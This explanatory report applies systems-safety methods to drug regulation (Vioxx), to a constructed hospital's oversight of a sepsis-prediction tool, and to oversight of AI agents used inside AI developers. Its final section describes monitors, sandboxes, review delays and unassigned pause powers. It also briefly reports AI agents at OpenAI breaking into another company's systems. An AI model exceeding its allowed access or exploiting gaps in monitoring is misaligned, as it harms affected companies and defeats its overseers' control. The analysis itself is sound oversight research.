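With drugs, the analyst has to apply the types both to withdrawing a drug and to failing to withdraw it. Leaving a dangerous drug on the market is unsafe, but a regulator that removed every drug at the first bad report would also deprive patients of drugs they need.

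The four types don't explain why an action was unsafe. The Vioxx label might have been late because the FDA didn't know about the risk, because it knew but was too busy, or because it couldn't make Merck agree.

### Six tests for each controller

To find the reasons, the analyst examines each controller separately. Leveson and colleagues ask about its powers, its information and resources, the pressures on it and the delays it faces. These questions can be written as six tests.

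| Test | Question |
|---|---|
| Authority | Can the controller compel the necessary change, or only recommend it? |
| Information | Does it learn the true state of what it controls, from sources it can check? |
| Resources | Does it have enough people, money and skill for the amount of work? |
| Independence | Can it decide without interference from those whose plans it might stop? |
| Incentive | Is it better off acting than doing nothing? |
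| Time | Can it detect the problem, decide and act before the harm occurs? |

The FDA's authority was weak. It could withdraw a drug's approval but rarely did, and in all ten safety withdrawals between 2000 and GAO's report, the company removed the drug voluntarily. The FDA had no explicit power to require milder steps, such as a new warning on the label, so it had to negotiate with the company. The possibility of withdrawal gave it some leverage, but such a drastic threat is hard to use in a dispute over a label's wording. Within the agency, the Office of New Drugs, which had approved Vioxx, made the decisions, and the Office of Drug Safety could only advise.

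The FDA had poor information about Vioxx from the start. When it approved the drug, only about 750 patients had taken either of the two lower doses for a year or more. Merck had also kept patients with recently diagnosed heart disease out of many trials, so the trials provided little information about the people most at risk. After approval, the FDA relied partly on reports of adverse events, which are weak evidence about heart attacks because so many people have them anyway. After the withdrawal, the trade publication Pink Sheet (2004) quoted an FDA official as saying that such data did not give the "high degree" of certainty that a clinical trial did. In Scientific American's *Avoiding Another Vioxx*, another official, Sandra Kweder, said that conflicting studies had "stumped" the agency and its advisers. This is a fair defence of individual decisions, but it also shows that the FDA, as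 a controller, lacked the feedback it needed.

Doctors were worse off, since much of what they knew about Vioxx came from Merck's sales staff and advertising. They seldom had time to read the original trial data, and patients who had seen the advertisements asked for the drug by name. Even a specialist could struggle to get more. Singh testified that he asked Merck repeatedly for further data from VIGOR without success, and that a Merck executive complained about him to his superiors. (Merck began sharing data promptly after Stanford protested.)

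The Office of Drug Safety had 106 staff in 2005, and the Office of New Drugs had 715. The difference in safety staffing was somewhat smaller than these numbers suggest, because the FDA estimated that the Office of New Drugs spent about half its time on safety, before or after a drug's approval.

The same arrangement raised the question of independence. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *FDA's Drug Safety System Fails to Protect Public*, editors of the Journal of the American Medical Association thought it unreasonable to expect one agency to approve drugs and also look for evidence that it had been wrong. However, the director of the Office of New Drugs told GAO that his medical staff could weigh a drug's safety against its effectiveness, the disease and the other treatments available. A separate office that looked only at harm might remove drugs that patients need.

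Incentives were a problem mainly at Merck, where Vioxx brought in $2.5 billion in 2003, or 11 percent of revenue. Leveson and colleagues doubt that a company in this position can be responsible for a drug's safety without strong independent oversight. They also point out that the law required companies to report all adverse events to the FDA, which gave them a reason to avoid any study that might find some.

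A controller can have independence or an incentive to act without having the other. Graham wanted to publish his findings but lacked independence. By his account, his managers pressed him to change his conclusions and withheld permission to publish. A doctor in private practice may be free from interference but gains nothing from spending time on a voluntary report.

### The time test

The last test can be written as an inequality:

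*time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to harm*

All four times need a clear start and end. The clock starts when the hazard begins. The time to act runs until the danger has fallen, which may be well after someone signs an order. The time to harm runs until losses exceed what the stakeholders have agreed to accept. If they will accept no losses, only testing before sale could pass the test. Monitoring a drug after approval never can, because it relies on finding patients who have already been harmed.

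Psaty's figure of six extra heart attacks a year per 1,000 patients gives a sense of scale. If one million similar patients took the drug, they would have 6,000 extra heart attacks a year, or 500 a month. Suppose the regulator would tolerate at most 3,000 before acting, which makes the time to harm six months. If it needs four months to detect the problem, one to decide and three to negotiate a new label, the total is eight months. The regulator fails the test, and 4,000 people have heart attacks. If it could change the label in two weeks without negotiating, the total would be five and a half months and it would pass. (The number of users, the limit and the delays are invented, and Psaty's figure compares high-dose Vioxx with naproxen in one group of patients.)

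Better detection would help the regulator in this example, but the power to change labels would be enough by itself. The FDA reviewed the VIGOR results for Vioxx in February 2001, but the label did not change until April 2002, 14 months later. Singh blamed a process that let a company keep stalling when it disagreed.

The new label may not have ended the delay either. Graham testified that it had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose. If he was right, the delay for patients on the high dose lasted until Merck withdrew the drug more than two years later.

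### Drift

A controller may pass all six tests at first and fail them ten years later. Drift is the gradual weakening of controls under ordinary pressures, without any single decision to weaken them. Couturier wanted to understand how the American system had drifted from a safe state to an unsafe one.

For example, in 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their applications, provided it met targets for review speed. The aim was reasonable, since patients were waiting for new drugs. But by 2005 the fees covered more than half of the Office of New Drugs' spending, and critics had begun to worry that the FDA saw the companies as its clients.

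GAO reported other changes that could indicate drift. The safety office and its predecessors had eight directors in ten years. The share of safety reviews that its main monitoring division started on its own initiative fell to 7 percent in 2004. A division that mostly answers other people's questions is less likely to find a danger nobody has asked about. GAO did not show that these changes delayed action on Vioxx, and each may have an innocent explanation. Even so, an analyst who had tested the office only once, in the early 1990s, would have had an outdated picture of it. Such tests, including those of an AI developer's safety team, need repeating when funding, leadership or workload changes.

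### Judging the reforms of 2007

Congress responded to Vioxx and other cases with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. To judge whether the Act would work, Leveson and colleagues used the system dynamics method from the NASA study to diagram the pressures on each party. They then combined the diagrams into two larger models, one of doctors' decisions to prescribe Vioxx and one of decisions to recall it.

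In the prescribing model, more prescriptions increase the company's earnings, which pay for more marketing, which leads to more prescriptions. Side effects are supposed to limit this growth, because as more people take a drug, doctors see more harm and prescribe it less. But this balancing loop works only as fast as people recognise and publish the harm. Doctors had written millions of prescriptions for Vioxx by the time people recognised its first severe side effects.

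The recall model has a loop of its own:

*higher expected earnings → more pressure to keep the drug on sale → lower chance of a recall → higher expected earnings*

Other pressures also affect whether a drug is recalled. The risk of lawsuits makes a company more willing to recall it, and a long remaining patent makes the company less willing. Within the FDA, the safety office pushes for a recall, while the office that approved the drug has its reputation to protect.

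The researchers then added the Act's provisions to the diagrams and followed the effects from one party to the next. They checked the safety requirements again for any that nobody could yet enforce properly, and proposed further controls for those. The table gives their view of the main changes.

| Change in the 2007 Act | Expected benefit | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA can change labels and require safety studies | It can act faster, without the company's agreement | The safety office still only advises the office that approves drugs |
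| Better data systems for adverse events | The FDA detects harm earlier | It still has to wait for the first side effects to appear |
| Closer control of advertising | Marketing has less influence on doctors and patients | The extra work may stretch the FDA's staff |
| Higher company fees, with about a tenth for safety monitoring | The safety office has more money | Its budget now depends partly on the companies it monitors |
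| Fewer exemptions for advisers with conflicts of interest | Companies have less influence on advice | Many of the best-qualified experts have ties to industry |

They concluded that most of the changes would have the intended effect, but that a few could be counterproductive. The clearest example is the fees, which improved the safety office's resources but somewhat reduced its independence, two of the six tests. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, had recommended paying for the monitoring from general taxation instead, but Congress did not do so.

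The broader criticism was that the Act dealt almost entirely with the FDA. Doctors still decided who took a drug and got much of their information about it from its manufacturer. Leveson and colleagues expected the pressures that had weakened the old controls to work against the new ones too. They recommended independent sources of information for doctors, more studies comparing drugs with one another, and closer tracking of drug companies' payments to researchers.

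These conclusions give the direction of each effect but not its size. Much of the data was proprietary or did not exist, so the researchers could not validate the models as a whole with numbers and used them only qualitatively. Instead, they asked people from drug companies, the FDA, healthcare and universities to review the models. That is a reasonable check on whether the diagrams include the right pressures, but Congress can't use it to determine whether the pressure from higher fees would outweigh the benefit of the extra staff, which is the main question about that provision.

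There is little later evidence, but it is mostly consistent with the criticism. Almost a decade after Vioxx was withdrawn, Scudellari's *How Safe Is Your Medicine Cabinet?* described clinicians and regulators still pushing to fix critical weaknesses in the FDA's monitoring of approved drugs. Fermont's *Pharmacovigilance strategy* (2019), a commentary on what Israel's new drug-safety system could learn from other countries, argued that duties to manage drug risks had fallen on industry alone and that health professionals had hardly taken part. Fermont cites the Vioxx analysis approvingly, so her judgement is not entirely independent of it.

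## Worked example: the oversight of a sepsis-prediction tool in a hospital

Many US hospitals use software that estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis from their records and warns the ward when the risk passes a set level. At least eight parties affect whether such a tool is safe, from the FDA to the nurse who receives the warning.

As with Vioxx, there are hazards on both sides, because a tool that misses patients can falsely reassure ward staff, and withdrawing a good tool can lead to deaths. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026), a review of how the US regulates hospital AI, cites a randomised trial in which the share of patients who died in hospital fell from 21.3 to 9.0 percent with a sepsis algorithm. The review adds that the trial did not clearly settle who would be responsible if the algorithm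 harmed someone.

### Federal rules since the test of Epic's model

Epic sells electronic health record systems to hospitals, along with a model that predicts sepsis. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published an external validation of the model, a test by people other than the developer on their own patients. The model predicted sepsis much less well than Epic had reported. The paper's title calls the model "widely implemented", so many hospitals were already using it by then. *Artificial intelligence in hospitals*, an editorial on legal liability (Gaddas, Ben Dhiab and colleagues, 2025), cites the validation as part of its evidence that hospital AI carries risks for patients.

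Other models have also done worse in a new setting. Researchers often measure a model by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Conteh and colleagues describe a tool for diagnosing COVID-19 whose AUC fell from above 0.95 on public data to about 0.70 once several hospitals were using it. A developer's figure is therefore a poor substitute for testing the model on the hospital's own patients.

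The rules at two federal agencies have changed since 2021. The FDA's role depends on whether the tool counts as a medical device. Congress has exempted software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, must support a professional's decision without directing it, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its advice.

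A sepsis alarm fails the last two conditions, according to the FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026). The alarm gives a specific diagnostic output, and a clinician who must act quickly is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning behind it. The FDA's earlier guidance also treated urgency as a reason for failing the third condition. The 2026 version drops most of that wording, as the National Law Review noted, but a sepsis alarm still counts as a device.

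A vendor might try to avoid device regulation by replacing the alarm with a list of risk scores. The guidance suggests this would not work if the scores covered the next few hours. In one of its examples, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble can escape FDA enforcement, but it is a regulated device if it predicts an event within 24 hours.

The guidance sets out the FDA's reading of the law but is not itself legally binding, so an analyst should check whether the FDA has cleared the product. Even if it has, the clearance rests on the vendor's evidence, and the FDA does not test the tool at each hospital that buys it.

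The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) influences vendors by certifying electronic record systems. Providers need certified systems to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments, as the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains. Vendors that want to sell to hospitals therefore have a strong reason to meet ONC's conditions.

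ONC used this influence in a 2024 rule that required vendors to disclose how they had designed and tested their predictive tools, and to manage the tools' risks. Mondaq's *ONC final rule on health data technology and interoperability focuses on AI* gives sepsis prediction as an example of what the rule covered. The rule called the disclosures "source attributes", and ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged doctors and nurses to ask their managers and vendors to "show me the source attributes!"

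These duties end on 28 December 2026. ONC published a rule in October that removes both the disclosure and the risk management requirements, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that the rule also ends an annual review requirement for AI tools. ONC argued that many of its certification requirements no longer improved the products and took time that developers could spend on innovation.

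The American Hospital Association had objected, asking ONC to keep the decision-support requirements as they were, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Others warned that healthcare providers would have to check products themselves and negotiate for features that certification used to guarantee. A hospital will still need to know how a vendor tested its sepsis tool, but from the end of December it will mostly have to get that information through its contract.

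In control terms, the change also removes some of the feedback that supports compliance with nondiscrimination law. ONC had presented the disclosures partly as a way to help clinicians comply with a federal rule against discrimination in the use of decision support tools. Nondiscrimination law still applies, but vendors no longer have to supply this information as a condition of certification.

### The accreditor, the vendor and the hospital

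Hospitals must meet Medicare's conditions, and can show that they do by passing inspection by a private accreditor such as the Joint Commission. Accreditors check things such as staff competence and emergency planning. These standards implicitly cover a sepsis tool, since a nurse who receives its warnings needs to know what they mean. The analyst has to read the accreditor's current manual to find out whether it also has requirements specific to AI.

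The vendor's remaining duties come from its customer contracts, nondiscrimination law and, where they apply, FDA requirements. The contract matters most for the tool's daily operation, because the vendor and hospital can use it to decide who tests updates and who receives which data. Two hospitals with the same product can therefore have different gaps if their contracts differ.

Gaddas and colleagues argue that hospitals have an institutional duty to ensure that AI systems are properly validated and maintained, and to train the staff who use them. A hospital that fails in this duty may be liable if a patient is harmed. Liability gives hospitals a reason to be careful, but a court normally hears a case long after the injury. Gaddas and colleagues also point out that a failure is difficult to trace to one party when developers, hospitals and clinicians are all involved.

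### How many hospitals check their models

Conteh and colleagues report figures from three studies of US hospitals, by Nong and colleagues (2025), Huang and colleagues (2025) and Hwang and colleagues (2026). The studies cover predictive models or AI generally, of which sepsis tools are one kind. "Bias" here means that a model works less well for some patient groups than for others.

| Study | Hospitals that checked accuracy | Hospitals that checked for bias |
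|---|---|---|
| Nong and colleagues | 61% | 44% |
| Huang and colleagues | 70.7% | 56.9% |
| Hwang and colleagues | 52.6% | 48.6% |

(Hwang and colleagues' figures are the remainders after the 47.4 percent that did not check accuracy and the 51.4 percent that did not check for bias.)

Huang and colleagues' percentages cover only hospitals that had adopted machine learning, while Conteh and colleagues do not make clear which hospitals the other two rows cover. Conteh and colleagues also describe the 61 percent as hospitals that checked accuracy "but not bias". This cannot be right if 44 percent of the same hospitals checked for bias, because the two groups would add up to 105 percent. These second-hand figures support only the rough conclusion that between three and five in ten hospitals do not check their models for accuracy.

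Checks after launch are at least as patchy. Huang and colleagues found that in 2024, 58.1 percent of hospitals monitored their models after putting them into use, and most of those had no continuous way to detect a decline in performance. A hospital that tests its model once can also give the same survey answer as one that tests it every month.

Most of the models come from the companies that supply hospitals' record systems. Conteh and colleagues report that 79 percent of all hospitals use models from these companies, but also that only 65 percent use predictive models at all. The 79 percent is presumably a share of the hospitals that use predictive models, which would make it about half of all hospitals (0.79 × 0.65 = 0.51).

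Conteh and colleagues also carried out a gap analysis of federal regulation. Two reviewers sorted laws, rules and guidance by the stage of a tool's life they covered. They classed a requirement as inadequate if it did not address a recognised need, incomplete if it left out important stages or settings, and insufficiently enforced if evidence showed that people systematically failed to follow it.

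They found four gaps: weak monitoring after tools go into use, too little protection against unequal performance, unclear accountability, and hospitals that lack the staff and money for oversight. These findings can show a legislator where regulation is weak, but someone has to trace the requirements through a particular hospital to find out which of its staff should have checked last month's update.

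### Finding out what happens in practice

An analyst can start with documents, because they are quick to collect. For a sepsis tool, these include the vendor's contract, the AI committee's charter and minutes, job descriptions, training plans and the procedure for outages.

Interviewees tend to give the official answer when asked "Who is responsible for updates?", so it is better to ask who dealt with the last update, what they checked and whom they told. The analyst should also speak to people at both ends of each link. If the informatics team, which runs the hospital's clinical software, sends the committee a monthly summary, a committee member should be able to describe the latest one. One interview per duty is not enough, since Dulac and colleagues found that the NASA employees they interviewed disagreed about every safety duty on the list.

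The analyst can check people's memories against the software's logs, which record when someone installed an update, changed the warning level or switched the tool off. Following a single event through all the logs is efficient. For a past update, the analyst would look for the vendor's notice, the person who received it, the time of installation and any comparison of the tool's performance before and after.

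The analyst can then label each link in the control structure as stated, inferred or absent. A link is stated if a current document, or a person at either end of the link, describes it explicitly. It is inferred if no document or person describes it but other evidence points to it, such as a log in which the warning level changes on the day after each committee meeting. It is absent if the analyst has looked where it should appear, asked people at both ends and found nothing. Links that the analyst has not yet examined should stay unlabelled so that they are not mistaken for gaps.

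These labels record how the analyst knows about a link, but a stated link may still work badly. For example, a committee's charter may give it a power it has never used. The analyst therefore has to note any sign of use, such as a date in the log, beside the label.

Absence is the hardest label to justify because the evidence may be somewhere else. Conteh and colleagues recorded a gap only when at least two independent sources pointed to it, such as a regulation and a published study. The same rule can work inside a hospital if the sources are independent, so a charter and an interview with the person who wrote it count as one source. Because the rule will miss a real gap that only one source points to, the analyst should keep single-source cases on a list of open questions.

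Every map also needs a date, because regulations change. Conteh and colleagues searched for regulations up to January 2026 and published their review on 14 October. They treated ONC's disclosure rule as a current but poorly enforced requirement. Two weeks after the review was published, ONC published the rule that abolishes that requirement.

### A constructed hospital

The hospital in the rest of this example is invented, as are its documents, staff and numbers. Its gaps were chosen to show how the method finds them, so they are not evidence of how common such gaps are.

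The hypothetical hospital is independent and has 350 beds. Two years ago, it bought an FDA-cleared sepsis tool. The tool runs on the vendor's servers and sends warnings to nurses' phones, and only the vendor keeps a record of them. ONC's new rule is in force. The table shows the eight controllers, with the actions and feedback that matter most for the tool.

| Controller | What it can do | What it learns |
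|---|---|---|
| FDA | Clear the tool for sale; act against an unsafe device | The vendor's test results; reports of harm that reach it |
| ONC | Certify the hospital's record system | The vendor's certification reports |
| Accreditor | Inspect the hospital; withdraw accreditation | What its inspectors see and read |
| Vendor | Change the model; issue updates | How many warnings the tool sends |
| Board | Appoint and fund the AI committee | A yearly report from the committee's chair |
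| AI committee | Approve AI tools; set the warning level; suspend a tool | A monthly summary from the informatics team |
| Informatics team | Install software; train staff; switch a tool off when the committee orders it | System logs; sepsis diagnoses; incident reports |
| Ward clinicians | Examine and treat patients | The tool's warnings; the patients' condition |

The losses to prevent are deaths and injuries from sepsis that staff treat too late. Three hazards could lead to these losses. The tool could stay in use while it misses more sepsis patients than the hospital has agreed to accept. Staff could stop responding to warnings because too many are false, a problem that Conteh and colleagues associate with poorly validated sepsis tools. The tool could also be unavailable while nobody looks for sepsis in any other way.

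The analyst turns these hazards into eight requirements:

| | Requirement |
|---|---|
| R1 | Before launch, someone tests the tool on this hospital's patients, including groups for whom it may work less well |
| R2 | After launch, someone keeps measuring how many sepsis patients the tool misses and how many of its warnings are false |
| R3 | Someone can suspend a faulty tool before it harms patients |
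| R4 | Everyone who receives warnings knows what they mean and how to respond |
| R5 | Someone re-checks each vendor update on this hospital's patients before the wards rely on it |
| R6 | Reports of harm reach everyone who can act on them |
| R7 | Staff can complain about the AI committee to someone outside it |
| R8 | The wards can still detect and treat sepsis safely when the tool is unavailable |

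R1, R2 and R5 are meant to show when the tool misses too many patients, and R3 lets someone stop it. R4 deals with how staff respond to warnings, and R2 also covers false warnings. R8 prevents the hazard caused by an outage. R6 and R7 help the hospital learn from problems the other requirements failed to prevent.

The second half of R1 comes from the concern about unequal performance. Conteh and colleagues describe a tool for sorting emergency patients by urgency that was right for 78.5 percent of adults but only 67.1 percent of children. A hospital that calculated only the overall accuracy would not see this difference, but it could still meet R1 if R1 required only a local test.

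### The responsibility map

In the map, the owner has the main responsibility for a requirement, and the others contribute.

| | Owner | Other contributors | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: local validation | AI committee | Informatics team ran the test; vendor supplied the tool's warnings; FDA had reviewed the vendor's own tests | Stated in the charter and the test report | Pass |
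| R2: monitoring after launch | Vendor and informatics team | None | Duties stated in the contract and the team's job descriptions; exchange of data absent | G3 |
| R3: power to suspend | AI committee | Informatics team switches the tool off | Stated in the charter | G4 |
| R4: staff training | Informatics team | Accreditor inspects training records | Training stated in the team's plan; accreditor's role inferred | Pass |
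| R5: re-checking of updates | Nobody | Vendor tests updates on its own data; FDA reviews some changes; informatics team installs updates | Local check absent | G1 |
| R6: reports of harm | Informatics team | Ward clinicians file reports; AI committee reads them | Stated within the hospital; links to the vendor and FDA absent | G5 |
| R7: complaints about the committee | Nobody | None | Absent | G2 |
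| R8: care during outages | Ward clinicians | Informatics team announces outages; board approves the plan; accreditor inspects it | Stated in the outage procedure; logs show that staff follow it | Pass |

ONC does not appear in the map. Before December, it would have contributed to R1 through the vendor's disclosures and to R2 through the vendor's risk management.

R1 passes because the hospital tested the tool properly. For three months before launch, the vendor recorded the tool's warnings without sending them to the wards. The informatics team compared these warnings with the patients' final diagnoses, overall and by age, sex and ethnicity. The committee then approved the tool. The hospital and vendor had shared their data under an agreement that ended on launch day.

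For R4, 96 percent of ward staff have completed the course, according to the training log, and the tool does not send warnings to the phones of those who have not. Nurses told the analyst that a patient can have sepsis even when the tool gives no warning, which was one of the main points of the training. The accreditor's part is only inferred, because its standards require competent staff but do not mention the tool.

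R8 passes on the evidence of two real outages. Both times, the informatics team alerted the wards within ten minutes, and the nurses went back to checking every patient against a paper list every four hours. Patients' records confirm that the nurses made these checks. A written plan alone would have been weaker evidence, because staff may not remember a procedure they have never used.

### Two requirements without an owner

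The hospital passed R1 for the version of the tool it tested. Finding G1 is that the vendor has since released four updates and nobody has checked any of them on the hospital's patients.

Three documents assign related duties, but none of those duties includes testing an update on local patients. Under the contract, the vendor tests each update before release, and the hospital is responsible for clinical use. The committee's charter requires it to approve new AI tools. The informatics team's procedure is to install updates and confirm that the system still runs.

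The analyst traced the latest update through the records to see whether anyone had done the test anyway. The vendor's notice went to the informatics team's shared mailbox. An engineer installed the update on a Tuesday night and confirmed that warnings still reached the nurses' phones. The committee's minutes do not mention the update, and the chair first heard of it from the analyst. The analyst found no evidence of the test in the logs, minutes or interviews, and can therefore label the check absent.

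Testing every update on data from many hospitals, as the vendor might do, lowers the risk. But the hospital tested the tool itself before launch because results from elsewhere might not apply to its patients, and the same may be true of results for an update that changes the model. ONC's old requirements would have given the hospital more information about the tool, but they would not have closed this gap because they didn't require local testing of updates either.

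Finding G2 concerns complaints about the AI committee. A nurse who distrusts the tool can write to the committee, but if the nurse thinks the committee ignores such letters, the hospital has no procedure for telling anyone else. The hospital has a general complaints line, but its staff forward anything about AI to the committee. The board hears about the committee's work only from the committee's chair. NASA's plan for its Independent Technical Authority had the same gap.

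A nurse could still write to the board or the accreditor, but the hospital cannot rely on staff to use a route that it has never told them about. When the analyst asked, the board's secretary could not remember any such letter, and several nurses did not know that they could send one. An experienced doctor might find this route without being told.

### Three requirements that fail despite having an owner

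R3 and R6 each have an owner, so the map alone shows nothing wrong with them, and R2 has two owners. The analyst can reach the remaining findings only by testing whether each controller has the information, authority and time to do its job.

G3 is an overlap. The vendor and the informatics team are both responsible for monitoring the tool, but they do not share their data. The vendor knows how many warnings the tool sends. The informatics team knows how many patients turn out to have sepsis. To measure how well the tool works, someone needs both lists:

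*sensitivity = sepsis patients the tool warned about ÷ all sepsis patients*

Suppose that in March the tool sends warnings about 200 patients. Fifty patients in the hospital have sepsis, and the tool warns about 35 of them, so its sensitivity is 35 ÷ 50, or 70 percent. At the start of April, the vendor issues a faulty update and the informatics team installs it. The tool again sends warnings about 200 patients, and 50 patients again have sepsis, but it warns about only 15 of them, so its sensitivity falls to 30 percent.

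Neither party would notice, because the vendor sees 200 warnings in both months and the informatics team sees 50 cases in both months. Nurses would receive 185 false warnings instead of 165, which is hard to spot across a whole hospital. The data-sharing agreement in place before the launch would have let the team calculate the sensitivity, but nobody renewed it.

The interviews help explain why. The head of the informatics team believed the vendor was monitoring the model's accuracy, while the vendor's account manager thought this was the customer's job. Conteh and colleagues report that no frameworks exist for dividing accountability among hospitals, developers, vendors and clinicians. Unless the contract specifies who sends which data to whom, each side can believe the other is monitoring accuracy.

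G4 concerns the power to suspend the tool. The AI committee's charter gives it this power, so the committee passes the test of authority. However, it meets only once a month, and untreated sepsis can harm a patient within hours.

To see how much the delay matters, suppose that nurses suspect a fault two days after the April update, despite the missing data. They tell the informatics team, which needs an hour to switch the tool off once the committee orders it. If the committee has just met, the next meeting is 30 days away, and the total delay is about 32 days. During that time, about 21 sepsis patients go without a warning that they would have received before the update. (The tool now misses 20 more patients a month than it used to, and the wards would recognise some of them anyway.)

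Almost all of this delay comes from waiting for a decision, so cutting the hour it takes to switch off the tool would make almost no difference. A decision on the day nurses raised the alarm would reduce the number of patients affected from 21 to one or two. That would still be too late for those patients, so faster decisions cannot replace the check before an update goes live.

The committee's charter allows emergency meetings, but five of the nine members must attend, and the committee has never held one. The head of the informatics team told the analyst that in an emergency she would switch the tool off. She probably would, but she has no authority to do so, and the engineer on duty at night might not take the same risk. The analyst can record this as an inferred link, but R3 still fails because the protection depends on who is at work.

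The last finding, G5, concerns reports of harm. Over the past year, ward clinicians filed 14 incident reports that mentioned the sepsis tool. Three described patients who developed sepsis without any warning from the tool. The informatics team passed all 14 reports to the committee, which discussed them. Up to this point the feedback link works, because the committee can change the warning level or suspend the tool.

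None of the reports went beyond the committee. The vendor's support log contains no complaint from the hospital about a missed patient, and the hospital has no copy of any report to the FDA. Yet only the vendor can repair the model, and the FDA may need to act if other hospitals have the same problem. R6 requires reports to reach everyone who can act on them, so a link that ends at the committee does not meet it.

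US hospitals are already legally required to report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have contributed to. Staff in the constructed hospital know about this duty and follow it for equipment such as infusion pumps. But when the sepsis tool gave no warning in the three cases, staff saw no sign at the bedside that a device might have failed, so they recorded the cases as late diagnoses rather than possible device failures.

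The vendor may then take the lack of complaints as a sign that the tool works well. Other hospitals using the same version do not learn about the three patients either.

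## Gaps found in the oversight of AI developers

The analyst in the sepsis example could read the hospital's logs and question its staff. Outsiders examining an AI developer usually have only what the company publishes and what the law requires of it. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) tested how much analysts can find from that material using systems-safety methods. The study appeared in June 2026, the month before AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. Some of its findings can be compared with what happened at a real developer, using OpenAI's account of that incident.

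### A developer assembled from public documents

The study concerns internal deployment, in which a developer's own staff use its AI models, sometimes before release. Staff give much of this work to agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by writing code and running commands. Carlucci and colleagues say that a developer has lost control when people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the changes agents make to its code, infrastructure, tests or deployment in time to prevent serious harm.

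AI companies do not publish one document that sets out who controls what, so the researchers wrote one for a generic developer. They drew on the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which describe the safeguards each company intends to apply as its models become more capable. They also used system cards (developers' reports on how they tested a model), other risk reports, and laws in California and the European Union.

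Engineers call this kind of document a concept of operations. It describes who may take which actions and what information they should receive. In a 2015 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Fleming developed Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method for finding gaps in such documents. An analyst using STECA checks whether each control loop is complete, whether the safety responsibilities are adequate, and whether the controllers coordinate.

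From their document, Carlucci and colleagues modelled 15 controllers.

| Kind of controller | Controllers in the model |
|---|---|
| AI systems | A classifier that can block single actions; a first monitor of agents' work; a second filter that sorts its alerts; a code reviewer; a monitor that searches past records |
| Infrastructure | Access security; limits on which commands agents may run; automated tests of security rules; sandboxes (isolated environments for running agents) |
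| People | Code reviewers; staff who approve unusual commands; a small audit team; incident responders; an executive safety officer; employees who report concerns |

Nine of the model's 15 controllers are machines. The document also mentions safety committees and a board of directors, but the model has no separate controller for either, and it excludes regulators because its boundary is the company. As a result, the study covers the daily supervision of agents in much more detail than the supervision of the company's managers.

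Combining several companies also makes the generic developer look better documented than a real one. For example, OpenAI reported a delay of about 30 minutes before a person reviews a flagged case, and Anthropic reported reviewing roughly thirty summaries a week. The description of the generic developer includes both figures. But if the combined document does not name the person responsible for an action, the researchers did not find a name in any of the companies' documents.

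### Two passes through the evidence

In the first pass, the researchers used only the companies' own publications and laws already in force. They recorded each control action in a table with its controller, what it controls and the feedback the controller receives. They labelled each entry as explicitly stated, implied or absent, and left absent entries blank instead of guessing. But if a practice was so common that a company might not bother to mention it, they assumed it existed and asked who maintained it.

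In the second pass, the analyst compares the resulting requirements with other evidence, such as research on how well monitoring works, investigative journalism and whistleblowers' accounts. For each requirement, the analyst decides whether the evidence shows that the developer meets it, shows a violation, or is insufficient to tell. Requirements with insufficient evidence become requests for disclosure.

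Separating the two passes prevents analysts from counting a company's promise as evidence that the company keeps it. For example, a developer may claim in its framework that it can pause a model. In the first pass, analysts record this power and look for who holds it and what information that person would act on. In the second pass, they look for occasions when somebody used the power and how long it took.

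The first pass produced about 50 items that were incomplete or inconsistent. The companies had described their monitoring and enforcement fairly fully, so most findings in those areas concerned whether the arrangements were fast or extensive enough. The 30-minute delay, for instance, starts when an interaction ends. If an agent works for eight hours, its first action may be eight and a half hours old by the time a person reviews it, although automatic checks can block some risky actions sooner. The volume of alerts also matters, as OpenAI had reported that about 1,000 moderately serious cases went to staff for further investigation over five months, or roughly seven a day.

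### Three patterns in the missing entries

The documents had much less to say about who sets policy and who coordinates the controllers. Carlucci and colleagues found three patterns there.

Four control actions had no named executor:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources a model may access
- assessing catastrophic risks from internal use and producing quarterly summaries
- pausing or restricting a model, or handing its work to a weaker but trusted model or to people
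- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California law requires the company to provide the risk summaries and the incident reports, but the public documents do not identify who inside the company does this. The researchers considered this gap especially important for the risk assessments and summaries, because outsiders should be able to verify that a company meets a legal obligation.

The second pattern is that the documents do not identify which person or team writes and updates the rules that access controls, command limits, automated security tests and sandboxes enforce. Suppose staff add one exception a week to the list of commands that agents may run without approval. Even if each exception is sensible and a reviewer checks it, after a year there are 52, and nobody has had the job of deciding whether the whole list is still safe.

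The third pattern is an imbalance between the powers to widen and narrow deployment. The executive safety officer can authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but the researchers found no named controller with the power to reduce a model's use. Their table partly contradicts this by also giving the officer decisions to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. A more cautious reading is that the officer can set limits when the company decides how far to scale up, but nobody is named as able to pull back a model already in use. This is almost the same gap as the lack of anyone named to carry out a pause.

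Five of the 21 control actions in the table have no stated feedback channel, a gap that the three patterns do not capture. Two of these are the safety officer's decisions on scaling and on early deployment. The documents therefore do not show what information the safety officer, the most senior person in the model, receives before making these decisions.

### What a missing name proves

Carlucci and colleagues do not claim that these owners are missing in practice. A company may have an emergency staff rota that it doesn't publish. Companies also write safety frameworks mainly to explain policy, so the frameworks may leave out job assignments that everyone at the company knows.

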